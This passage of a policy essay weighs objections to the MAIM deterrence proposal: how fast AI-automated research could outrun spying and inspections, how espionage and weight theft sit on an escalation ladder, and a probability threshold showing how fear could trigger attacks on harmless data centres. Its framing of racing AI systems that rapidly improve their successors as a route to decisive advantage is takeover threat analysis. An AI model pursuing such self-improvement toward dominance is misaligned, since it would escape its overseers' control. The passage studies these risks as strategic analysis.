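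The objection about speed is more serious. A project might go from an ambiguous sign to a decisive advantage faster than a rival can collect evidence, interpret it and act. If AI systems took over most of the research, the interval between S and C could shrink to weeks, while D might stay the same because officials would still have to read the reports and agree on a response. AI systems that rapidly improve their successors are one of the main worries of Hendrycks and colleagues. Arnold doubts that spying and inspections could keep up.

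Arnold also expects work on superintelligence to be spread over many companies and sites. He counts at least a dozen American developers of frontier models, and more in allied countries. An intelligence service would have to watch all of them, and he thinks Chinese companies would be much harder to infiltrate than American ones. Watching so many developers would be a real burden, but few of them can afford the largest training sites, so a service could concentrate on those. He is more convincing when he points out that MAIM relies on an inspection technology to deal with dispersed development, and that this technology does not exist yet and may not arrive in time.

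Spying can start a confrontation, because the target may take it for theft. Hendrycks and colleagues' ladder of escalation puts espionage on the lowest rung and the theft of model weights on the next, among acts of covert sabotage. Arnold adds that a state might spread false information to play down its progress. A rival that expected this would stop believing reassuring evidence, even when it was true.

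### How much evidence would justify an attack

Arnold worries about mistakes in both directions. A government that misses a real project could lose its independence, and one that attacks a harmless data center could start a war. A simple calculation shows why fear makes the second mistake more likely. Let p be the probability that a suspected project is a real bid for dominance, L the loss if such a bid succeeds, and A the expected cost of attacking, including retaliation. If an attack would certainly stop the project, attacking looks worthwhile when p × L is greater than A, which means when

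p > A / L

If a government thinks a rival's success would be 50 times as bad as the consequences of an attack, it would attack at any probability above 2 percent. Even the more cautious of the two analysts who studied the order of 100,000 chips put the probability at 5 percent before seeing any evidence. Her government would therefore have attacked before she saw any evidence, even though the target was quite possibly a cloud service for hospitals and banks.

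Covert sabotage lowers A, because the victim may not retaliate against an attack it does not notice. The threshold then falls further, so the government would interfere with more harmless projects, but each mistake would do less damage. This is a fair argument for MAIM's emphasis on quiet methods, but only if the sabotage stays quiet and the victim does not mistake an ordinary failure for an attack.

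Inspections could prevent some of these attacks, as Hendrycks and colleagues hope, but they would have to be very good. An inspection that found nothing would lower the cautious analyst's probability from 5 percent to below 2 percent if it had at least a 62 percent chance of finding a real project. For the other analyst, who started at 50 percent, getting below 2 percent would require at least a 98 percent chance of finding a real project anywhere in the country, including at undeclared sites.
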